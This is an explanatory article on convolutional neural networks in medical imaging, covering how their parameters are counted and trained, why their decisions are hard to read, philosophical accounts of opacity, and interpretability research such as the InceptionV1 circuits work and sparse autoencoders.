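# Why clinicians and operators hesitate to use convolutional neural networks they cannot read

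## What is a convolutional neural network, and what are its millions of parameters?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that processes an image by sliding small learned filters over it, layer after layer, until it has reduced the image to one or a few scores. A score may represent the chance that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, or that a camera frame contains a pedestrian. CNNs have dominated computer vision since 2012, when one won ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into a thousand categories. Within a few years researchers had applied them to screening for diabetic eye disease, classifying skin lesions and finding cancer in lymph nodes, as Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues describe in *Convolutional neural networks* (2018), an introduction for radiologists.

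Many of the people who would have to act on these scores, from radiologists to operators of camera-guided machines, hesitate to do so. A common explanation is that CNNs are opaque, in that an engineer can inspect every number inside one and still not learn why it gave a particular output. Surveys and trials suggest other causes too, and how much of the hesitation is due to opacity remains an open question. To answer it, we need some idea of what the numbers are and where they come from.

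### From pixels to a probability

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a greyscale X-ray, each number gives the brightness of one pixel, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour photograph has three such grids, for red, green and blue. The grids a CNN takes in are often small. For example, *RadImageNet*, which trained several standard networks on radiology scans, resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 numbers per grid.

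The basic operation is convolution. A filter, also called a kernel, is a small grid of numbers, typically 3 × 3. The program lays the filter over one patch of the image and multiplies each filter value by the pixel beneath it. It adds up the products, plus one more number called the bias, and writes the result into a new grid called a feature map. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation until the filter has covered the whole image.

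Suppose a filter has three identical rows of −1, 0, +1 and a bias of zero. If every row of pixels in a patch is 10, 10, 200, each row contributes 190 and the total is 570. An evenly grey patch gives a total of 0 because the products cancel. The mirror image of the first patch, with rows of 200, 10, 10, gives −570. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges that brighten from left to right.

Each total then goes through the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes f(x) = max(0, x). The 570 stays as it is and the −570 becomes 0. The network needs this non-linear step because convolution only multiplies and adds, and two rounds of multiplying and adding amount to one larger round. Without a non-linear step between layers, a stack of a hundred layers could compute only what a single large layer could.

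Each position in a feature map is one unit of the network, and the unit's value for a given image is its activation. Activations differ from image to image. The network's parameters are its filter values (the weights) and its biases, which stay fixed after training.

One or more convolutions are usually followed by a pooling step, which shrinks the feature maps. The most popular kind, max pooling, divides a map into 2 × 2 squares and keeps only the largest value in each, so a 26 × 26 map becomes 13 × 13. Pooling has no parameters. It reduces later computation and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts. For example, moving an edge by one pixel often leaves the pooled map unchanged.

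A real layer has many filters, and each produces its own feature map, or channel. A layer with 64 filters turns one X-ray into 64 channels. Each 3 × 3 filter in the next layer spans all 64, so it has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. Stacking layers also widens the area of the image that affects a unit. A unit's activation depends on a 3 × 3 patch of pixels after one 3 × 3 layer, a 5 × 5 patch after two, and a 7 × 7 patch after three. Pooling makes the patch grow much faster. Later layers can therefore respond to larger and more complicated patterns than edges.

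The last steps of the network turn its feature maps into a score. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the last convolutions produce 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 values each. The program averages each map to a single number, multiplies the 2,048 averages by 2,048 weights, and adds the products and a bias to get a score z. For a yes-or-no question, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−z) converts z to a value between 0 and 1, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. To choose among several classes, the network computes a score for each, and a related function, softmax, converts the scores into values that add up to 1. Neither formula ensures that 88 of every 100 patients with an output of 0.88 are ill, although people read these outputs as probabilities.

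### Counting the parameters

A simple model has few parameters. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. It has two main parameters, one to multiply each input, and their sizes show how much weight the model gives to age and schooling.

For a convolutional layer with filters of k × k, C_in input channels and C_out output channels, the number of parameters is

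k × k × C_in × C_out + C_out

where the last term counts one bias per filter. A 3 × 3 layer from 64 channels to 64 has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 + 64 = 36,928 parameters. A 3 × 3 layer from 512 channels to 512 has 2,359,808, and four of them come to 9,439,232, nearly ten million. *DCT-Conv* (2020), a paper on a compact way of coding filters, has a table of ResNet-50 with the same figures: 36,928 for the 3 × 3 layer in the first block after the opening layer, and 4,719,616 for a pair of 512-channel layers near the end.

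The size of the image does not appear in the formula, because the same filter serves every position. A layer that linked every pixel of a 224 × 224 image to every position of an equally large output map would need about 2.5 billion weights, while one 3 × 3 filter produces such a map with nine weights and a bias. The number of channels drives the count up. Eight times as many channels on both sides of a layer means 64 times as many weights, so the parameters are concentrated in the deep layers, far from the input image. By this formula, about 15 million of ResNet-50's 25.6 million parameters are in the last of its four groups of convolutional layers.

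Four designs are common in medical imaging. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, runs filters of several sizes side by side and reduces the number of channels before the filters that need the most computation. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). ResNet-50 consists of blocks that each add their input to their output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. In DenseNet-121, from *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016) by Huang, Liu and colleagues, each layer takes in the feature maps of all earlier layers in its block and adds only 32 of its own. U-Net, from *U-Net* (2015) by Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, labels every pixel, for instance to outline a tumour. It first shrinks the image while doubling the channels at each step, then enlarges it again. Two of the counts below come from the model list of Keras, a widely used software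 library.

| Network | Layers with weights | Parameters | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 22 | about 6.8 million | sum of the layer figures in Szegedy and colleagues |
| DenseNet-121 | 121 | 8.1 million | Keras |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 25.6 million | Keras |
| U-Net | 23 | about 31.0 million | formula above, applied to the design of Ronneberger and colleagues |

The totals for InceptionV1, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 include a final layer for the thousand ImageNet categories. A hospital's version of ResNet-50 with a single output would need 2,049 parameters in that layer instead of 2,049,000, bringing the model's total to about 23.5 million. In U-Net, a single layer at the narrowest point of the design, with 1,024 input channels and 1,024 output channels, has 9.4 million parameters.

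Networks with more parameters are not always more accurate. In the Keras list, VGG16, an older network with 138.4 million parameters, classifies 71.3% of ImageNet images correctly, while DenseNet-121 classifies 75.0% correctly with 8.1 million. On a smaller set of photographs, Huang and colleagues matched the accuracy of a ResNet with 10.2 million parameters using a DenseNet with 0.8 million. Even the smallest of these networks has far too many parameters for anyone to go through one by one, as Rudner and Toner do with age and schooling.

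### How training sets them

Nobody chooses any of these values. Engineers decide how many layers and filters the network has, how large the filters are and how training proceeds; Yamashita and colleagues call such settings hyperparameters, to keep them apart from the parameters that training finds. At the outset the parameters are usually random numbers. The program runs a batch of labelled images through the network and measures the error with a loss function. The usual one for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label: 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every parameter, how the loss L would change if that parameter rose slightly, and the program moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

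w := w − α × ∂L/∂w

Here w is the parameter and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Repeating this adjustment many times is called gradient descent. He and colleagues trained their networks on 1.28 million photographs in batches of 256, for up to 600,000 updates, or about 120 passes through the collection. Every update changed parameters throughout the network. The final values came from this process, and there is no record of what any of them is for.

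Medical datasets are usually much smaller. Ronneberger and colleagues trained U-Net to trace cell membranes from 30 annotated microscope images of 512 × 512 pixels, which gave them about 7.9 million labelled pixels for 31 million parameters. They enlarged the training set by randomly distorting the images. Developers can also use transfer learning, in which they start from the parameters of a network already trained on a large collection, often the ImageNet photographs of animals and household objects, and continue training on medical images. Many of the final network's filters may therefore have been learned largely from those photographs. The RadImageNet team offered an alternative starting point by training ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two Inception networks from random values on radiology images with 165 diagnostic labels.

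Developers then measure the finished network on a test set, images that played no part in training. Three measures recur in this literature:

- Sensitivity is the share of images with the condition that the network marks as positive.
- Specificity is the share of images without the condition that the network marks as negative.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random image with the condition scores higher than a random image without it (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance).

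Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off chosen for the score. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 will generally catch more disease and raise more false alarms. AUC sums up performance over all cut-offs, including many that no clinic would use. A program that marks every image as positive has a sensitivity of 100%, so sensitivity means little without specificity. Published work often omits one of the two. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, from August 2026, covers 127 studies of networks that classify photographs of the mouth. Of these studies, 80.3% reported sensitivity, 44.1% reported specificity and 30.7% reported AUC.

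### CNNs beside transformers in 2026

Vision transformers are now used alongside CNNs. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, much as a language model cuts text into tokens, and computes how the patches relate to one another across the whole image, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring values. Its parameters also come from training on examples, so switching from a CNN to a transformer does not in itself make a system easier to read. For segmentation, the task of outlining organs and lesions, *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the development from U-Net to transformers and then to the Segment Anything Model, a large pretrained model that users steer with prompts. Models like this, which are trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, are called foundation models. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*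 (2025) labels 2017 to 2021 a "Hype Era" in that field and 2022 to 2025 a "Reality Check", and expects hybrid systems and stricter validation from 2026 on.

CNNs are still more common than transformers in published research. Among the 127 oral-cancer studies, 90.6% used a CNN and 19.7% used a transformer, including 13.4% that combined the two. The transformers appeared mostly from 2024 onwards. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, published in October 2026, sorted 213 studies by their main architecture. U-Net and its variants were the most common at 19.2%, followed by ResNet variants at 13.6%. Transformers accounted for 9.4% and were growing fastest. Together, the convolutional families made up about 60% of the studies in that review.

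It is harder to establish which architectures hospitals have installed, because manufacturers' public documents often don't name them. Many of the imaging products now in use probably still rely on CNNs, but the evidence is indirect. *Clinical AI in Radiology*, a review from March 2026, describes CNNs as the most widely used models for recognising findings in radiological images. It explains that transformers have had limited clinical use because they typically need larger datasets and more computing power.

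## Why can the reasons for a decision not be read from the parameters?

A trained CNN is a formula, and anyone with the file containing its design and parameters has the whole formula. They can calculate the score for any X-ray, look up every intermediate value, and get the same result each time. Rudner and Toner therefore consider "black box" not quite the right term. But researchers cannot connect the millions of numbers to reasons a person would recognise, for example to explain why a network mistook a cat for a dog.

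Doctors also work with formulas that they can read. CURB-65, a bedside score for the severity of pneumonia, gives one point each for new confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/L, a breathing rate of 30 or more per minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. If a patient scores 3 for confusion, fast breathing and age, the doctor can name those three reasons and object to one of them. Perhaps the patient has had dementia for years and the confusion is not new, so the score should be 2. Each term has a name and adds one point for every patient who meets it, whatever the other terms are.

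Nobody can go through a CNN in this way. Reading ten million parameters at one a second would take 116 days without a break. A hundred readers sharing the job could finish in about 28 hours, but they still would not know why the network had flagged a particular X-ray.

### Inputs and units without names

Unlike the terms of CURB-65, which are facts about a patient, the inputs of a CNN are the brightnesses of single pixels. The pixel in row 90, column 64 of a chest X-ray may show lung in one patient and rib in the next, and what it shows also changes if the patient stands slightly further to the left. Its brightness therefore doesn't make sense by itself, and no doctor has an opinion on what it should be. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay on what people mean when they call a model interpretable, Lipton (2016) points out that a person can understand a model part by part only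 if each input makes sense by itself.

Some filters in the first layer can be read. The edge filter with three rows of −1, 0, +1 has nine weights, which multiply neighbouring pixels directly. Weights in later layers multiply the activations of other units. A 3 × 3 filter in the last group of ResNet-50 has 4,608 weights, which multiply values from 512 channels in the previous layer. To interpret one of these weights, a reader would need to know what its channel responds to, which depends on the channels before it, and so on back to the pixels.

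Nobody labels a CNN's channels during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys, try to work out afterwards which computations a trained network performs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. A programmer may call a variable "heart_rate", but the compiled version that the machine runs has only a numbered place in memory. A CNN is harder to read than this comparison suggests because, unlike the compiled program, it never had a version with names.

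A network's design does not show what its parameters represent. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on photographs of pets and one on chest X-rays, have the same diagram. Even when researchers build a network whose layers copy the steps of a known algorithm, the learned parameters help determine what the trained network computes, according to *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026).

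The size of a weight also doesn't show how much it matters. In CURB-65, confusion would count double if it earned two points instead of one. In a CNN, though, an engineer can multiply all the weights and the bias that feed a channel by 10 and divide the weights that carry the channel onward by 10 without changing the output for any image, because ReLU(10x) equals 10 × ReLU(x). The order of the channels is also arbitrary. For 64 channels inside a block, there are about 10^89 possible orders, and all of them give the same result if the next layer's weights are rearranged to match.

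### One unit, several concepts

After training, researchers can try to name a network's units by checking which images activate them. They could easily label a unit that responded only to pacemakers, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a neuron in an image-processing transformer that responded strongly to circles, squares, and the colours pink and red, but only weakly to triangles and blue objects. CNNs have such units too. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises work by Hesse and colleagues, who split individual mixed channels of a CNN into several channels with one concept each.

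A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of activations instead of its own unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, demonstrated it in tiny networks that had to pass five artificial features through two units and recover them on the other side. When each feature was rarely present, training found a way to keep all five. It placed them like the corners of a pentagon, with each feature represented by a pair of activations:

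| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit 1 is involved in all five features and unit 2 in four, so neither unit can be named after a single feature. Feature B is spread over both units, so a person who observed only one of them could not identify it.

The next layer can still tell the features apart most of the time. To test for a feature, it multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers, adds the products, subtracts 0.31 and applies ReLU. If only A is present, the activations are 1.00 and 0.00. The test for A gives 0.69 and the other four give 0, which is correct. If A and C are both present, their pairs add up to 0.19 and 0.59. The tests for A and C then give 0 and the test for B gives 0.31, so the layer misses both features that are present and detects B,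 which is absent.

Superposition therefore works only if features seldom occur together and the network can tolerate some interference between them, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory. The book adds that rare features are natural candidates for sharing units, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference. If the same holds in medical imaging, the signs of rare diseases would be among the hardest to find in single units. This prediction comes from toy models, and networks used in hospitals may behave differently.

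When a layer has to represent more features than it has neurons, some features must share neurons, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes. A larger layer would not necessarily prevent sharing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that polysemantic units, which respond to more than one concept, also appear in networks with capacity to spare. For example, suppose a layer has two units, and training stores one concept as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both units then respond to both concepts, although each concept could have had its own unit. Training does not favor separate units when the next layer can use either arrangement equally well.

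Labelling units by the examples that activate them most strongly can also be misleading. The same review cites a 2021 experiment in which the top examples for random mixtures of units formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. A person who sees a theme in a unit's top ten images may therefore have learned little about what the unit does in the network.

### Weights that change from image to image

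Suppose that every input and every unit had a clear name after all. The effect of one input would still depend on the others. In CURB-65, fast breathing adds a point whether or not the urea is high. Even a very small network can behave differently:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

| Input (x1, x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | ReLU(x2 − x1) | y | y after raising x1 by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
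| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The output is 2 in both cases. Raising x1 increases it in the first case and lowers it in the second, so no single number describes how much x1 counts. Averaging does not help, because if both cases are equally common, the average effect of x1 is zero, which would wrongly suggest that the formula ignores it.

The formula computes the distance between the two inputs. It reduces to y = x1 − x2 where x1 is larger and to y = x2 − x1 where x2 is larger. Each expression is as simple as a bedside score, with fixed weights of 1 and −1. The weights swap when the input crosses the line x1 = x2, because one ReLU switches off there and the other switches on.

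A deep ReLU network works the same way on a larger scale. For any given image, each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero. Once it is settled which ones do which, only multiplying and adding remain, and the whole network collapses into one linear formula. For a greyscale X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels, the score before the final sigmoid is

z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀₁₇₆x₅₀₁₇₆ + c

with one weight for each pixel. (Max pooling fits this picture too, since it passes on one of its four values and drops the rest.) The formula holds for all images that switch the same units on and off, and these images make up a linear region. An image in another region generally has other weights. An engineer can calculate the 50,176 weights that apply to one patient's X-ray, and some heatmaps start from them, but the next patient's X-ray will probably need a new set.

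The number of regions can grow very quickly with depth. For an input x between 0 and 8, the function |x − 4|, which needs two ReLUs, has two straight pieces. Adding a second layer to get ||x − 4| − 2| makes four pieces, and a third layer, |||x − 4| − 2| − 1|, makes eight. With a suitable input range, ten such layers have 20 ReLUs and 1,024 pieces, and 50 layers have 100 ReLUs and more than 10^15 pieces. In ResNet-50, the first layer alone has 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 units, so the number of conceivable on-off patterns for that layer has more than 240,000 digits. Most of these patterns never occur, and a trained network may have far fewer regions than its design permits. But a million training images can fall in at most a million regions, so nobody could list them all by running the network on examples.

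People can read a network region by region if it is small enough. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of miniature networks that serve as test cases for interpretability. One of them has ten parameters and picks out the smaller of two numbers, making about one error in 13,000 cases. The researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions, examined the linear formula in each, and derived the error rate from the parameters alone. They consider this a full understanding of the network. They would not accept the same procedure for a much deeper one, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would become longer than the list of parameters.

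Regions may still be a better place to look for meaning than single units. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the "polytope lens" of Black and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that a meaning can stay consistent within a region even when directions in the network have several meanings each. This could help explain how a network responds to one image and its close neighbours, but there would still be too many regions to describe the whole network this way.

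### Which kind of opacity is this?

Philosophers and computer scientists analyse opacity in several ways, which lead to different remedies. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the way machine learning works. Ordish and Hall applied her distinctions to healthcare in *Black box medicine and transparency* (2020), a report for the Wellcome Trust. A radiologist who uses a commercial CNN may face all three kinds. The manufacturer keeps the parameters secret, the radiologist has never studied neural networks, and even someone who had could not find a reason in the parameters.

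A contract could remove the secrecy, and a course could remedy the technical illiteracy. But the engineer who trained the network already has the access and the skills, and still cannot say why an image scored 0.88. The remaining barrier is the mismatch Burrell describes between optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023), which aims to build a more comprehensive taxonomy, likewise suggests that the best way to make a system transparent differs from case to case. A hospital that negotiates access to the parameters has removed one barrier, but should not expect to find the reasons for a decision in them.

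Lipton's strictest standard for a transparent model is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in a reasonable time, carry out every calculation that leads to the output. CURB-65 meets this standard because a person can calculate the score in under a minute. ResNet-50 performs 3.8 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, according to He et al., which is far more than its number of parameters because it reuses each filter at many positions. At one operation a second, a person would need about 120 years to work through a single X-ray.

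Decomposability, which Lipton treats separately, requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. A CNN fails this test because individual pixels have no such explanation, and neither do most of its units and weights. A simple model can pass the test and still mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Ordish and Hall borrow a similar case from a textbook by Christoph Molnar, where a model of house prices gives extra rooms a negative weight because it already counts floor area. A reader can therefore easily read the fixed weights of a bedside score but still draw the wrong conclusion about the disease from them.

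Lipton also considers whether people can understand the training procedure, which he calls algorithmic transparency. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution. They have no such guarantee for deep networks, and training runs that start from different random values can end with quite different parameters. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared thousands of networks that process sequences and found that those that performed equally well could have very different internal solutions. They did not study CNNs, but if CNNs vary as much, an explanation of one version may no longer apply after the manufacturer retrains the network.

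"Algorithmic transparency" has since acquired another meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows Lipton's three-part scheme but applies the term to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be fully inspected. A CNN with a published parameter file would meet this definition but not Lipton's. A buyer who reads the term in a product description should ask which meaning the manufacturer intends.

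In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) defined opacity in relation to a particular person at a particular time. A process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if that person, given the kind of being they are, could never know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run through too many steps too quickly for anyone to check.

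Whether a CNN is essentially opaque depends on which parts of its computation count as relevant. If every multiplication counts, no human will ever know them all, just as no human will ever know every calculation behind a weather forecast. If only the general rule behind the multiplications counts, the opacity may be a gap in current knowledge that research could close. Humphreys leaves this open, saying that the relevant elements depend on the kind of process. He also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on why a complete record can be useless. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. Finding the reasons for a decision in a list of a CNN's activations for one X-ray presents the same difficulty.

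Some of the experts whom Ordish and Hall consulted disliked the term "black box" because they believed that anyone with enough expertise and information could in principle interpret any model. This is a reasonable objection to essential opacity, since nobody has proved that a CNN's general rule is beyond human understanding. But it is of little use to a clinician who has to decide within hours. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees, which leaves room for both the experts' objection and the clinician's difficulty.

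Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), objects to the emphasis on speed and on tracing steps. Even the simplest computer calculation is too fast to follow as it happens, yet a person can examine it afterwards. And being able to trace one path through a program does not amount to understanding the program, since the path might be the one that ends immediately in an error message. She separates three things that a person might know:

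- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule that turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Creel's scheme fits a CNN best because it separates what an engineer has access to from what is missing. Creel notes that someone with the parameters and a new image could trace every neuron's response and predict the classification, but it would remain unclear why the network got the image right and how much each neuron contributed. Functional transparency is missing because the engineer knows the training algorithm but not the algorithm that training produced. A map of the parts helps with ordinary software but is little use when the parts are thousands of tiny, simple units.

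Run transparency matters in hospitals because an image can be corrupted before it reaches the network. Creel's example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer's memory and corrupt the data. In radiology, a scanner update or a faulty resizing step could alter the pixels, and even a perfect understanding of the parameters would not reveal the change. A doctor who asks why an X-ray scored 0.88 may therefore need to know about the network's general rule, that day's image, or both.

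### Is the number of parameters to blame?

Size makes a CNN harder to check, but something large can still be easy to use if each answer needs only a small part of it. A table of ten million rows could list a drug dose for every combination of age, weight and kidney function. It would have more entries than DenseNet-121 has parameters, yet a nurse could use it by finding one row. She might not know why the dose is right, but she could see exactly what it depends on. Similarly, a decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have over a million end points, but each patient passes through only 20 questions. Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to get one answer. In a CNN the two are hard to separate, because it uses nearly all its parameters for every image.

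A table could not replace a CNN, because the number of possible greyscale images of 224 × 224 pixels has more than 120,000 digits, and a useful system has to handle X-rays that nobody has seen before. The table example shows only that size alone does not make a system hard to follow. Lipton adds that a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Ordish and Hall also call complexity a poor measure of comprehensibility. They mention experiments in which people generally found trees and tables easy to understand, but caution that these experiments recorded people's impressions rather than testing their understanding.

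Even small networks can be very hard to understand. After the ten-parameter network, ARC analysed one with 32 parameters that finds the second-largest of three numbers, and the researchers believe they more or less fully understand it. Another, with 432 parameters, finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons compute. For instance, one neuron tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the researchers could not explain the network's accuracy as a whole. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described networks with dozens to hundreds of parameters as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

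ARC's researchers want to derive a network's accuracy from its parameters at least as efficiently as one could measure it by running examples. A radiologist would be content with much less, such as knowing whether a score depended on the lung or on a label in the corner of the film. The 432-parameter network therefore does not prove that useful partial explanations of a CNN are impossible. But although ResNet-50 is about 59,000 times larger, the small network makes it hard to argue that opacity begins only at millions of parameters.

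Large networks can even be easier to describe than small ones if they are untrained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also from ARC, deals with networks that have random parameters and very many units in each layer. Its method uses mathematics alone to estimate their average behaviour more efficiently than running them on random inputs. No parameter in such a network has a special role, so averages describe it well. Training adjusts the parameters to one another, and averages are then no longer enough. Removing nine-tenths of a CNN's parameters would make it quicker to run and check, but the inputs would still be pixels, the units would still have no names, and the weight of each pixel would still vary from image to image.

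## How much of such a network have researchers managed to understand?

In the longest attempt to read a CNN, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI set out to reverse-engineer InceptionV1, which has about 6.8 million parameters. Starting in 2020, they published their findings in Distill, an online research journal, as a series called Circuits. They use "circuit" to mean a group of neurons and the weights that connect them, and "neuron" to mean a whole channel, since one filter produces all the values in it.

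In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) divided the task of understanding a network into finding out what every neuron responds to and then working out what the weights between neurons do.

### Naming the neurons

The images that most activated a neuron labelled 4b:409 were photographs of dogs. Researchers could not tell from the photographs alone whether the neuron detected heads, snouts, or a type of fur that grows only on heads.

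Feature visualisation helps to separate such possibilities. A program starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels x in the direction that raises the neuron's activation a:

x := x + α × ∂a/∂x

Feature visualisation uses nearly the same step as training, but it changes the image instead of the network's parameters. For neuron 4b:409, it produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly like a face, so Olah's team concluded that the neuron was closer to a head detector than a fur detector.

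By 2020 the team had studied thousands of neurons in this way and with other techniques. Olah reported that they understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the first five layers, known as early vision. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, these layers progress from raw pixels to boundaries and simple shapes such as circles, spirals and triangles, and then to eyes and crude versions of very small heads. But Olah also said that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network".

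### How InceptionV1 detects curves

The team examined ten curve detectors most closely. They are all in the same layer, and each responds most strongly to curves facing a different way. Edge filters in the first layer feed detectors for short, rough lines, which feed detectors for clear lines and early curves, which feed the ten curve detectors. At each position, a curve detector's weights are positive for lines that run along its curve at that point.

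A simplified detector for an arch shows how this works. Suppose earlier neurons report whether a line is rising, level or falling in the left, middle and right of a patch, and the arch detector multiplies their activations by these weights:

| Part of the patch | Rising line | Level line | Falling line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Right | −1 | 0 | +1 |

An arch rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right, so it scores 3. A straight level line scores 1. A bowl falls and then rises, so it scores −1, which ReLU turns into 0. InceptionV1's detectors behave similarly. Flat or broken curves activate them weakly, and curves that face the wrong way produce the most negative totals before ReLU.

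The researcher Nick Cammarata checked one of the detectors by sorting more than 800 images by hand without seeing its activations. His labels matched the activations well. Simple drawings of curves also activated the detector, some to 24 standard deviations above its average. The evidence was less clear for weak activations, which are far more common than strong ones. When the team weighted each activation by its size and frequency, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors, including curves too subtle for Cammarata to notice, and to misfires on noisy images. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

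In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested whether they understood InceptionV1's algorithm for detecting curves by trying to write it themselves. One of them used a short program to set the weights of a circuit with about 50,000 parameters, without looking at the original values. The handmade circuit detected curves, and its responses were close to InceptionV1's over a range of sizes and orientations, but it was less robust to changes in colour and texture. The researchers had reproduced how the network recognises the shape of a curve, but not everything it uses to find curves in ordinary photographs.

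Symmetry made the job manageable. If ten line detectors feed ten curve detectors, there are 100 small grids of weights to read. But if the weights depend only on the angle between line and curve, researchers need to read only the ten grids that feed one curve detector, because the other 90 are rotated copies. Many detectors in the earlier layers are also rotated copies of one another. Over the whole circuit, symmetry reduces the work by a factor of about 50, so understanding 50,000 parameters takes about as much work as understanding 1,000.

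Those 50,000 parameters are only about 0.7% of InceptionV1. The rest may not simplify in the same way, since later neurons respond to more specific things than edges and curves. In chest X-rays, for example, nearly every patient is upright and has the heart on the same side, so a network is unlikely to learn ten rotated versions of an enlarged heart.

### Splitting mixed neurons into features

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, kept the team from analyzing the rest of the network in this way. Olah listed them in 2020 as a barrier to complete understanding. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) calls them a roadblock for circuit analysis based on neurons. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026), a paper on image generators, describes Inception's readable early layers as a lucky exception.

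Sparse autoencoders offer a way around the problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each set of activations x as a sum of features, with many more features available than there are neurons. In its basic form, training minimises

(error in reconstructing x)² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The second term is a penalty that pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, and λ sets how strict it is.

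The toy network that stored five features in two units shows why the penalty helps. Suppose its two activations are 0.31 and 0.95. Feature B at strength 1 would produce them, but so would features A and C together at strength 1.62 each. The penalty is 1λ for the first explanation and 3.24λ for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder toward B. B is the right choice if features seldom occur together, but the network may not use the simplest description.

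Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered, filling gaps in the family that Cammarata and colleagues had studied. Gorton also examined a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which shrank as the penalty became stricter. Gorton presented these as chosen examples in "a very early report", so they don't show what share of mixed neurons can be split cleanly.

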